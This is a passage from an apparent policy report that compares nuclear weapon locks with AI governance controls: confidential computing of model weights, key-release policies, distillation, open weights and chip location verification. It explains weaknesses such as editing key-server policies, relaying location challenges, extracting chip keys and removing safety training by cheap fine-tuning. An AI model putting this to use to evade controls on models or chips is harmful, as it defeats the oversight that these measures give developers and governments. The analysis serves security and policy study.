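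American officials don't regard the problem as solved. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), which sets the overall rules for safety, security and use control, directs researchers to pursue technologies that would make unauthorized use impossible without remanufacturing the weapon. That sounds much like what Stein and Feaver described in 1987. It may still be a research goal because only some weapons meet the standard or because the department now has a more capable adversary in mind, but the public documents don't settle the question.

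### Safety devices that look like locks

American weapons also contain switches that stay open until they receive a particular signal and jam if the signal is wrong. The Department of Defense compares them to electrical combination locks, but their purpose is to prevent accidents.

The handbook describes a barrier that surrounds the components critical for detonation and keeps out stray electrical energy, such as lightning. The gateways through the barrier are switches called strong links. Each strong link closes its circuit only when it receives a unique signal, a pattern of long and short pulses that is extremely unlikely to occur by chance. One strong link requires a pattern that a person enters to show that the detonation is intended. Another responds to a pattern that the weapon itself usually generates when it senses the right flight path.

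Severe fires and crashes can destroy any barrier, so designers add weak links. These are components that the weapon needs to detonate but that fail under milder conditions than the strong links do. In a fire, for example, a weak link should fail before the strong link does, so that the weapon is already unable to detonate when its barrier fails.

The unique signal shows most clearly that this is a safety system. Sandia designed some strong links around a pattern of 24 events, each of two possible kinds. If the events were random, the chance of a match would be

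1 ÷ 2²⁴ ≈ 1 in 17 million

That pattern is in effect a longer code than the six digits of a category D lock, but it is generally unclassified and always the same for a given type of strong link. Publishing the pattern doesn't make lightning any more likely to produce it. But a thief who had read it could produce it on purpose, so the weapon also needs a lock with a secret code.

Officials set the standards for safety and use control in different units. An American weapon must have no more than one chance in a billion of detonating prematurely over its lifetime under normal conditions, and no more than one in a million in a credible accident. The physicist Sidney Drell explained in 1993 how two strong links satisfy the second limit. Each can isolate the warhead with a failure rate below one in a thousand, and if their failures are independent,

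1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Multiplying failure probabilities works for accidents because two different mechanisms are unlikely to fail together by chance. It doesn't work for an intelligent adversary, who can study both mechanisms and attack them in the best order. The Department of Energy therefore specifies classified delay times for the use control equipment.

Intent also determines which specialists examine an unauthorized act. Under the department's definitions, a technician's dangerous mistake is a safety matter, but the same act is a use-control matter if the technician does it deliberately to cause a detonation or gain control of the weapon.

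Some devices provide both safety and control. The Department of Defense credits the sensor that checks a weapon's flight path with both, because it prevents detonation in a storage accident and stops a thief who has a warhead but no missile to launch it on. The two purposes can also conflict. The Department of Energy prefers passive safety measures, which work without detecting anything or taking any action, whereas an active protection system must detect and act.

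### Why delay is enough, sometimes

The official definition of use control includes delay. The Department of Energy explains in its surety order that "prevent" implies an absolute assurance, which nobody can give. It keeps prevention as a goal and requires measures that at least delay unauthorized use.

That time is valuable because armed forces will be trying to get the weapon back. The Department of Defense has two basic rules for the physical security of nuclear weapons: deny unauthorized access and, if that fails, take any action necessary to regain control immediately. A lock that someone can eventually defeat is good enough if

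time to defeat the lock > time to notice the loss + time to find the weapon + time to retake it

If guards notice a theft after 20 minutes, find the weapon an hour later and need 30 minutes to retake it, recovery takes 1 hour and 50 minutes in total, just inside the lower end of Taylor's estimate for the early lock. A tracking device that saves half an hour is as useful as a lock that holds for half an hour longer. The U.S. Department of Energy sponsors research on technologies to help recover weapons.

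The calculation depends heavily on how soon anyone notices a weapon is missing. Anderson recounts that in 2007 the US Air Force lost track of six hydrogen bombs for 36 hours. Airmen in North Dakota had loaded a plane with six cruise missiles that they wrongly believed carried dummy warheads. Several people were supposed to check the missiles before takeoff, but each check failed or never took place. The plane flew to Louisiana and stood unguarded on the runway for nine hours. If someone had tried to steal the weapons, a lock that held for four hours would have been little help.

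Delay is also less useful when no recovery force can come. A government that seizes weapons on its own territory may have months to work on them with its best scientists. Ukraine was in roughly this position after the Soviet Union broke up. It had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its soil, but Russia controlled the codes and the command system. The locks left time to recover the weapons by negotiation instead of by force. Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give them up, so the locks never had to hold indefinitely.

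### What the lock leaves unprotected

A lock does not protect the nuclear material, because a weapon that has disabled itself still contains plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A state with a weapons program might reuse the material in its own device, and a terrorist group without that ability could still threaten to scatter it. Guards and recovery teams therefore have reason to pursue a disabled weapon almost as urgently as a working one.

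A lock also doesn't protect the weapon's design. Someone who takes a weapon apart can learn from the pieces even if it can never detonate again. They can learn the lock's design the same way, which is why the Department of Energy (2010) restricted that information too. Anderson cites Auguste Kerckhoffs's nineteenth-century principle that a cryptographic system's security should depend on its key and not on keeping the design secret. By that principle, a lock should withstand a thief who has the drawings. American practice follows the principle only partway. Officials have discussed the general approach openly, but they keep many details secret in case the lock is weaker than they believe.

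Finally, the lock offers no protection against an authorized person who has the code, because it cannot check whether that person has a valid order. The main safeguard is the two-person rule, which requires at least two cleared people to be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a weapon. The Department of Defense also requires each of them to know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The 2007 incident is a warning about the limits of such rules. If one inspector misses an error one time in ten, five independent inspectors should all miss it only once in 100,000 times, but people tend to check less carefully when they know that others are checking.

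The protection is weakest in a war. When B-1 bombers stood on nuclear alert, crews unlocked the permissive action links before takeoff and relied on a separate coded switch to prevent release without an order. An analysis in War on the Rocks argues that American safeguards focus on the period before the president authorizes nuclear use, and that the danger of an unauthorized launch grows after a first limited strike. By then some crews have working weapons and valid codes, and whether they stop at the targets in their orders depends on discipline and communications.

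## Does keeping model weights secret control how they are used?

In the stolen-server example, thieves who took encrypted weights without the key could neither read nor run the model. This protection is easy to provide while a server is switched off but harder while it is running, because the processor needs the decrypted weights to compute, and whoever operates the machine can normally read its memory.

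Homomorphic encryption in principle lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. But *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that it can require up to 10,000 times the time and storage of ordinary computing, which rules it out for large models. The practical alternative is confidential computing, which decrypts the weights only inside a trusted execution environment. It can hide a model from the owner of the machine that runs it. The conditions the model's owner sets for releasing the decryption key determine whether it also controls what people do with the model.

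### From encrypted file to running model

The security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic published a fairly full design in June 2025. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) assumes three parties who don't trust one another: the model's owner, the user who sends it prompts, and the service provider who owns the computers. The weights reach the chip in six steps:

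1. The model's owner encrypts the weights. The encrypted file can sit in ordinary cloud storage, since nobody can read it without the key.
2. The provider's machine starts a small loading program inside the trusted execution environment. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code.
3. The hardware signs an attestation document that contains the fingerprint and a newly made public key. Only the program inside the environment can decrypt messages locked with that public key.
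4. The program sends the document to a key server, which checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those the owner has approved.
5. If everything matches, the server locks the weights' decryption key with the public key from the document and sends it back. An eavesdropper on the provider's network gets nothing useful.
6. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory, loads the model, and starts answering prompts.

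AI chips are separate from a server's main processor, so the protection has to cover them too. In the design's preferred arrangement, the AI chip has its own trusted execution environment and turns off debugging features that could reveal what is in its memory. Nvidia has sold chips with this capability since the H100.

The loading program contains no secrets. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want its source code open to inspection by every party, because a program that can decrypt the weights could also leak them. Whoever compiles the program could still add code that isn't in the source. One remedy is for each party to compile the same source separately and check that the results are identical.

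All of this depends on the signature in step 3. If someone steals the hardware's signing key, or the hardware measures the program incorrectly, the key server will give the decryption key to an impostor.

### What it costs to run

A few years ago, the slowdown from confidential computing was a plausible reason not to use it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same workloads with protection on and off, on a single server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, but their results broadly agree with those of Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich, who tested the older H100.

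| Chip | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | Inference | 4–8% |
| B200 | Inference, well configured | about 1–3% |
| B200 | Inference, poorly configured | 30–40% |
| B200 | Training on eight chips | 10–13% |

With protection on, the chips still do arithmetic at full speed. The slowdown comes from encrypting communication, including every instruction that the main processor sends to an AI chip. Asad and Grunseid found that protection added about 12 microseconds to each instruction. Their test program, which imitated a language model, sent 181 instructions for each step of its output and ran 2.4 times slower with protection on. When the program bundled the instructions and sent them all at once, the slowdown shrank to 4%. Larger batches of work also reduce the slowdown, because the fixed delays are shared across more work. Chrapek and colleagues saw this on the H100, and *EnclaveX*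 (2026) reports the same on its successor, the H200.

Bundling helps less with training, because the chips constantly exchange results and the hardware has to encrypt all that traffic. A loss of 10–13% would add about 10 to 15 days to a 100-day training run. The figure may not hold for the largest runs, which use thousands of servers, because Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers. They also assumed the system was secure and measured only its effect on performance.

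Performance is no longer much of an obstacle to using confidential computing for inference, but the technology still isn't a standard part of buying access to a model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that Nvidia documents its confidential computing but that none of the four vendors studied offered it through their APIs.

### When the key comes with conditions

If the key server releases the key to any genuine chip running the approved loading program, the weights stay secret, but whoever has the machine containing the chip can use the model for anything. The thieves whose stolen chips unlocked the weights at start-up could do this.

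Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that with a key server, someone who wants to decrypt the weights must satisfy the server's policy instead of knowing the key. The policy can include any condition the server is able to check, even one unrelated to who might read the weights, so the owner can also use it to control what the weights are used for.

| Condition for releasing the key | What it achieves | What the holder can still do with the model |
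|---|---|---|
| Genuine chip and approved loading program | The weights stay secret while the model runs | Use it for anything |
| Approved safety software as well | The model won't run without its safeguards | Anything the safeguards miss |
| Approved place | The model won't start elsewhere | Use it for anything in that place |
| Permission that expires | Use ends unless the owner renews it | Use it for anything until then |

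None of these conditions restricts the chip. A borrower who loses access to one model can load or train another on the same hardware.

Microsoft's commercial confidential inference service already sets conditions on software. It publishes a policy that names the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it, and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question), according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). A proposed enclosure for AI chips, flexHEG, would go further. A developer could encrypt weights so that only particular devices could decrypt them, and only with safeguards against misuse in place. Petrie and colleagues, who proposed flexHEG, suggest that one state could use it to give another permanent, private access to a model without letting the recipient copy the model or remove the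 safeguards. The access would be permanent because a state that feared losing it in a crisis might refuse any model whose permission could expire.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, and the startup Mithril Security built an early working example. Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a "custodian" who leases a valuable model to a "borrower". The borrower runs it on its own machines but isn't trusted with the weights. The demonstration gave the custodian three things:

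- The borrower could not read the weights, which is confidentiality.
- The custodian received reliable reports of how much computing the borrower did, which is verification.
- The custodian could shut down inference with a switch that the borrower could not remove, which is use control.

The Future of Life Institute imagined the United States leasing advanced models to allies on these terms. This would be much like the arrangement at the allied airfields of 1960 after the nuclear weapons there were fitted with locks, when the ally held the weapon and the Americans held the code. The demonstration was far from ready for such use. It ran on ordinary Intel processors, which are slow for large models, and its makers said they would have to deal with certain hardware attacks before anyone could rely on it.

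A key server that checks conditions only when it releases the key enforces them only at start-up. A program that already has the key in memory will keep running after the owner changes the policy, so enforcing an expiry date requires a program that either shuts itself down or must regularly renew its permission to run. The demonstration dealt with this by building the off-switch into the protected software that ran the model.

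The policy also has to be protected from tampering, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat as one of the main weaknesses. Anyone who can edit the policy can grant themselves the key. If the owner uses the cloud company's own key service for convenience, an attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account can do this with a small edit. Running a separate key server avoids the problem but is difficult to engineer. Owners also have to remove the fingerprints of old versions of the loading program from the approved list, because a version with a known flaw can still get the key while it is listed.

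One proposal for especially dangerous models is to keep the key server offline except when someone needs to start the model. Commanders kept codes at headquarters for much the same reason. Both practices make authorized users wait, including anyone who needs to restart the model.

### Misuse by people who are allowed in

Like a permissive action link, confidential computing doesn't restrain someone who has authorized access. If a paying customer asks for help with a cyberattack, the protected environment decrypts the request, runs the model and returns the answer without exposing the weights. Safety software inside the environment may refuse the request, but then the software controls use, while the hardware ensures that nobody has switched the software off.

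People can also use a model without having its weights by going through someone else's account. In April 2026 an unauthorized group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model the company had released only to selected users. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, counts this among the most significant recent security lapses at AI companies.

### Learning from the answers

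Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a strong model many thousands of questions, collects the answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The copy is imperfect and has different weights, but it can acquire many of the original's abilities at much lower cost. Companies often use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models.

In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to their joint advisory on distillation (2026), the companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They allegedly used the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers, and a gray market of intermediaries that concealed where the requests came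 from. The agencies accept that distillation is legitimate in itself, but object to the scale of this activity and the breach of terms of use.

Some of the dates in the agencies' account conflict. The agencies say DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models by distilling other models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the agencies themselves date R1's release to early 2025. Later updates to DeepSeek's models might explain part of this. The general accusation is better supported, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported large campaigns earlier in the year, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes.

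Protecting the weights does very little against distillation, because distillation needs only the model's answers, which the service exists to provide. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists trusted execution environments as a hardware defense against "model extraction / distillation", but these are different threats, and what the hardware can stop is extraction of the weights.

The agencies therefore recommend monitoring and shaping use. They want companies to look for suspicious accounts and traffic patterns, share what they find, and "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. Altering responses is a form of use control, and it has the usual risk of denying authorized use. An honest customer whose heavy traffic looks suspicious would get worse answers without knowing it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued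 in April that the abilities of distilled models might not last as detection improved. If he is right, companies that depend on distillation will fall behind over time, though they will keep what they have already learned.

### Models with public weights

Confidential computing cannot keep weights secret once a developer has published them. Anyone can download an "open-weight" model, run it on their own hardware and alter it without the developer's involvement. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that this deprives developers of some safeguards, such as monitoring how people use the model. Publication is also permanent in practice. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they release the weights.

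Safety training is easy to remove by fine-tuning. In a 2024 experiment that Gomes cites, researchers did it with as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. He stresses that they did this to a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, as well as to an open one, and concludes that restricting open weights misses the real vulnerability. That seems too strong, because the company behind a closed model can inspect fine-tuning requests, close an account or withdraw the service, while the publisher of an open model can do none of these.

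The weights of a distilled model can also be published. If the agencies are right about DeepSeek, R1 gained some of its abilities from closed American models, and R1's weights are public. The American developers would then have lost control over who can use those abilities, even if they kept full control of their own weights.

### What a sealed environment hides from an inspector

Confidential computing was largely a response to customers who didn't want cloud companies looking at their data. O'Gara and colleagues describe the current version as a way for a cloud company to run customers' software without access to what they put in it. A regulator may want the cloud company to have that access. If a customer trains a forbidden model inside a protected environment, the cloud company can't see it and can truthfully tell an inspector that it doesn't know what the customer trained.

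The protection also removes some of the usual ways to find out how chips are being used. Asad and Grunseid report that Nvidia's chips disable detailed timing and profiling tools in protected mode, because those tools could leak information about the workload. The cloud company still knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and it can measure the power they draw, which the protection hardly changes. These facts put a rough upper limit on how much computing took place, but they don't reveal its purpose. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) described it as an open question whether such outside data can reliably identify a workload, and warned that customers might disguise their work by adding noise or splitting it between accounts and providers.

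The same conflict affects efforts to stop misuse. In the most private version of Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, users encrypt their prompts so that only the protected program can read them. The company therefore can't check the prompts itself for attempts at distillation or hacking. The monitoring software would also have to run inside the protected environment, where it could flag suspicious requests and keep the rest private. Users could at least inspect its source code to see what it flags.

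Attestation can resolve the conflict if the signed statement covers what the inspector needs to know. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests that customers prove particular facts about their work, and rejects giving cloud companies direct access to customers' code and data. For example, a customer might prove that it ran a required safety test without revealing the model. *Attestable Audits* (2025) applies the idea to safety benchmarks, so that an auditor can trust the result without seeing the weights, although everyone still has to trust the hardware manufacturer.

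The loading program in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design is deliberately generic so that it can run many different models. Its fingerprint shows that the approved loader is running but not which model it has loaded. For a statement to prove compliance to a treaty inspector, it would also have to include a fingerprint of the weights or, for a training run, of the code and data.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose that chips sign certificates stating that a particular model came from particular code and data. A limited version has already been built and published. But a developer could hand over truthful certificates for its permitted work and hide the rest of its work. Baker and colleagues therefore want the records to be complete as well as authentic. They suggest using secure boot, which lets a chip start only approved software, to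 prevent the owner from deleting a certificate or failing to make one. Even complete records from known chips would reveal nothing about a data center that inspectors didn't know existed.

In his April survey of hardware mechanisms, Ansari concluded that more research and development was needed before AI chips could prove facts about a workload to a regulator, without revealing the model, reliably enough for governance. Scale is one difficulty. O'Gara and colleagues warn that auditors may learn little from one chip's trusted report about a job spread over thousands of chips. Recognizing forbidden training and getting a chip to refuse it is even harder.

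### How well companies protect weights now

The usual scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the research organization RAND. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 distinct ways of attacking a developer to get its weights and defined five security levels according to the attacker that each should be able to stop:

| Level | Attacker that the defenses should stop |
|---|---|
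| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-backed groups |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Two years later, the leading companies were around the middle of the scale. On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. A company at SL3 should be able to keep out organized criminals but not skilled hackers working for a government. Detailed requirements for the top of the scale are recent. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), first published in May 2026, sets a standard for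 data centers that would have to resist the most capable states.

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the RAND report strongly recommends confidential computing, where available, for the higher security levels, SL4 and SL5. The environment must generate the encryption key and keep it inside, run only audited and signed code, and resist physical attacks. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that the most dangerous models might need to stay sealed from the start of training, so that even the developer's staff never have direct access to the weights. An employee trying to steal the weights would then face much the same barriers as an outsider.

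Existing products have trouble meeting those requirements. Baker and colleagues describe the track record of hardware security features as "mixed at best" and cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies. That count depends partly on how hard people looked for vulnerabilities, and manufacturers can fix some of them with updates.

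Physical attacks are a more basic problem. Researchers with physical access to the machines have broken trusted execution environments of this kind, and vendors generally treat such attacks as outside what their products are designed to stop. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a trend toward environments that run with very little slowdown, even if that means giving up resistance to physical attacks. Hardware vendors and cloud companies develop these products together, and this tradeoff is reasonable if the cloud company is trustworthy and guards its buildings well.

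The protected environments in today's AI chips mostly depend on attackers not having physical access to the hardware. That assumption is much less reasonable when a server is stolen or a model is leased, because the adversary then has the hardware. Locks on nuclear weapons are a more demanding case, since they have to withstand a thief with a workshop and plenty of time. A custodian who leases a model to a borrower it distrusts would be relying on the chip's protections in a situation that vendors exclude.

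Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief who gets only the encrypted weights can store them until the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption. The weights lose value as newer models appear, so the encryption may need to last only a few years. The risk is greater for a model with a dangerous ability, such as designing a pathogen, because the ability doesn't become less dangerous when a better model comes out.

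The methods a company has discovered for training better models are also worth stealing. In a follow-up report, RAND extended the five levels to these "algorithmic insights". They are harder to protect than weights because they are spread among many people and documents. A rival that learns them still has to pay for its own training run, but it could build a comparable model without the original's weights.

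## Does knowing where a chip is stop its use?

A rival that steals a company's weights or training methods still needs chips to use them. American export rules are meant to keep the most advanced chips out of China, and the Chip Security Act would make it easier to check whether exported chips have stayed where they should. The leading technical method is delay-based location verification, which uses the time a chip takes to answer a message to calculate the farthest away the chip could be.

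### How timing limits distance

GPS might seem the obvious way to locate a chip. But its signals often can't get through a data center's walls, and a smuggler can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains. Delay-based verification uses the data center's internet connection instead. It needs trusted machines at known places, called landmark servers, and a chip with a secret key of the kind that remote attestation uses. A check has three steps:

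1. A landmark server sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives, then checks the signature.

Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The signature shows which chip answered, and the time limits how far away it can be, since no signal travels faster than light:

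greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in empty space. In a 10-millisecond round trip, a signal can travel at most 3,000 km, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Light in optical fiber moves at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km if the signal went through ordinary fiber. With a microwave link, the chip's holder could reply in time from farther away, but no equipment would allow a reply from beyond 1,500 km.

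Real replies take longer than these figures suggest because cables follow indirect routes, routers hold messages in queues, and the chip needs time to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the fiber limit, so a nearby chip can look as if it might be far away, and a slow reply proves very little about where the chip is. A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is close, because delay can't make a distant chip look near.

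One server is sometimes enough to show that a chip is outside a country. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. The same reply time to a server in Hanoi would only place the chip within a circle that includes much of southern China. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so ruling out China from there would take a reply in under 2 milliseconds. With several servers, the chip must be where all their circles overlap, and the closest server usually narrows the area most.

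Some systems go further and estimate the chip's most likely position. O'Gara and colleagues describe converting the delays to several servers into distances and finding the point that fits them best. This gives a more precise answer but is easier to fool, because it depends on how long messages normally take. Avellar warns that a smuggler could shorten the usual delay with a private high-speed connection or lengthen it by sending traffic over a longer route, though neither trick can get a reply back faster than light.

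### Answering from somewhere else

Suppose a smuggler moves a chip to Shenzhen but leaves an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur to reply in its place. The computer forwards the challenge to the chip and passes back the chip's signature. The cities are about 2,500 km apart, so the detour adds at least 25 milliseconds over fiber, and the reply arrives too late to show that the chip is in Malaysia.

The trick works if the computer in Kuala Lumpur has the chip's secret key and can therefore sign for itself. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract the key. They propose identifying chips by small physical differences that are hard to copy, known as a hardware fingerprint. Their method recognized chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests.

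Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, use a fingerprint based on how long different parts of a chip take to reach its memory, and argue that it closes the gap that a relay exploits. That claim seems too strong for the system they tested, which timed replies from the host machine and measured the fingerprint separately. One full scan of a B200 chip took about 2.5 seconds. A host in the approved location could answer the timing messages itself and forward the much slower fingerprint test to a chip in another country.

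### What the tests found

A rudimentary version of location verification has worked on Nvidia's H100. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the demonstration used servers from Google's cloud service, so a full system might not need its own servers.

Alpay and Alpay give more detailed results from chips they rented in 2026. They timed replies from the host machines to measuring points around the world and used the speed of signals in fiber to convert each time into a maximum distance. They then drew a circle of that radius around each measuring point and checked whether the area where the circles overlapped excluded a set of decoy locations.

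| Machine | Measuring points used | Radius of smallest circle | Decoys ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | 9, but not Reykjavik |
| V100 | 167 | 298 km | All 11 |
| B200 | 168 | 79 km | All 11 |

The system placed the B200 within 44 km of its claimed data center and the V100 within 270 km. The results differed mainly because of how close each chip was to the nearest measuring point. For the B200, the reply took 0.79 milliseconds, which means the chip was at most 79 km from that point. That is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to find a building.

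Another measuring point reported an impossibly fast reply from the B200, and Alpay and Alpay discarded it because its registered location was evidently wrong. A real system would have to guard against someone causing the same problem deliberately. Avellar notes that a smuggler who gained control of a landmark server could fake the times. The tests also used cooperative hosts and no signed replies from the chips, so they are better evidence of accuracy than of security.

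Avellar puts the cost of the necessary firmware, the built-in software that runs a chip, at under $1 million. Transformer cites an estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The top of that range is close to the value of the one shipment that thieves hijacked in California. The server estimate doesn't include the cost of inspectors to follow up on suspicious results.

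### How many chips go missing

In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. But on December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

The amount of AI computing power smuggled to China is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent measures computing power, so a single newer chip can count as more than one. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

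Epoch AI found evidence for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in indictments and investigative reporting alone, so the low end of its range is plausible only if investigators have already found almost everything or some of the reports are wrong.

Other estimates measure different things. Tavenner cites a figure of more than 450,000 chips across 2024 and 2025. An earlier CNAS estimate, which AI Frontiers reported, was about 100,000 chips in 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to a million depending on the assumptions.

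Almost all of this concerns diversion. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that shell companies like the Malaysian one CNAS described usually relabel the chips, ship them to China, and then disappear. A shipment may contain a handful of chips or 10,000. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, also found diversion routes through universities and traced the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer already under US scrutiny.

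The value of a location check depends on whether the chips were stolen or smuggled by their lawful buyer. A theft victim wants the chips back and reports their serial numbers to the police, so if a stolen chip later answers a landmark server, the reply gives the police a lead. When the lawful buyer is the smuggler, nobody reports a loss, and the buyer has a strong reason to make it look as though the chips have not moved.

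In the Super Micro case, according to Avellar, the indictment alleges that the defendants set up non-working replicas, with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, of servers they had already shipped to China. One of them allegedly impersonated an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Such replicas might satisfy an inspector who checks only the stickers, but they couldn't sign a cryptographic challenge.

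Location checks don't work until someone installs the chip and connects it to a network, so they reveal nothing about chips in a warehouse or on a ship, where much of the diversion happens. OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* reports that US authorities have hidden tracking devices in some suspicious shipments. For other shipments, officials would need a record of where each chip should be and a date by which it should first check in.

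### The Chip Security Act

The House version of the act, H.R. 3447, has become less specific since its introduction in May 2025. The original text, in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Exporters would have to report credible information that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user, or that someone had tampered with it. The department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user.

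The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The committee's text doesn't require trackers on the chips themselves, although BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes the bill as relying on them. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that ping-based checks, which time a chip's replies, are only one option and that the Commerce Department would choose which to use. The department would have a year to impose the requirement.

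Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. The criticism is fair, because a company with enough warning has time to move chips in or set up replicas before an inspection.

Supporters want the measure in the annual defense authorization bill because Congress almost always enacts that bill. The House advanced its version on July 22, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). Rehman wrote in November that negotiations were continuing and the final text was due in December.

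*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 paper from CSET, the Georgetown research center where Feldgoise works, similarly recommends letting companies try different methods before the government settles on any of them. But it would make a single organization responsible for knowing where every chip should be and reporting any that are elsewhere, even after several resales. Otherwise, each seller could say that the next owner was responsible for a missing chip.

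### What Nvidia can do

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposes the bill. In July 2025 it joined other industry groups in asking for a technical feasibility review before any legislation. In March 2026 it called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, gave a different account in an interview that *MIT Technology Review* published on November 12. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), he said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the location requirements. They never put it in writing, he said, but their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

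Foster's account is believable because Nvidia already sells a product that does part of the job, though he wants the bill to pass and there is no public record of the conversation. He and the association may be thinking of different tasks. Reporting the location of a customer who cooperates is easy, but getting a reliable answer from a smuggler who controls the building and the network is much harder. The objection is also weak against a bill that would accept on-site audits.

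Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence software in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor the health and configuration of their chips across many data centers. Avellar reports that Nvidia is developing a location check that measures the delay to Nvidia's own servers. Nvidia offers attestation through Fleet Intelligence for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but not for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The company has said that location verification would be optional and that the software is not a kill switch, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*.

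A smuggler would not install optional software. Shortly before Huang's testimony, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, so that the Commerce Department could audit the identity and location of their chips. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule covers "neoclouds" (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The rule would presumably not cover a shell company that claims to be buying chips for its own use.

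CSET would prefer a certified third party to run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia earns money from the sales that its own checks might expose.

### The right place and the wrong user

A chip can pass every location check while someone in China uses it remotely. In his opening statement at the Senate Banking Committee's December 3 hearing, chairman Tim Scott cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In such a case, location data would show that the chips are where the export license says they should be, but not who has rented them.

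The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, stresses that ping-based location software would not reveal what models a chip is training or what data it is processing. This protects customers' privacy, but it also means the software can't detect forbidden training.

### After the alarm

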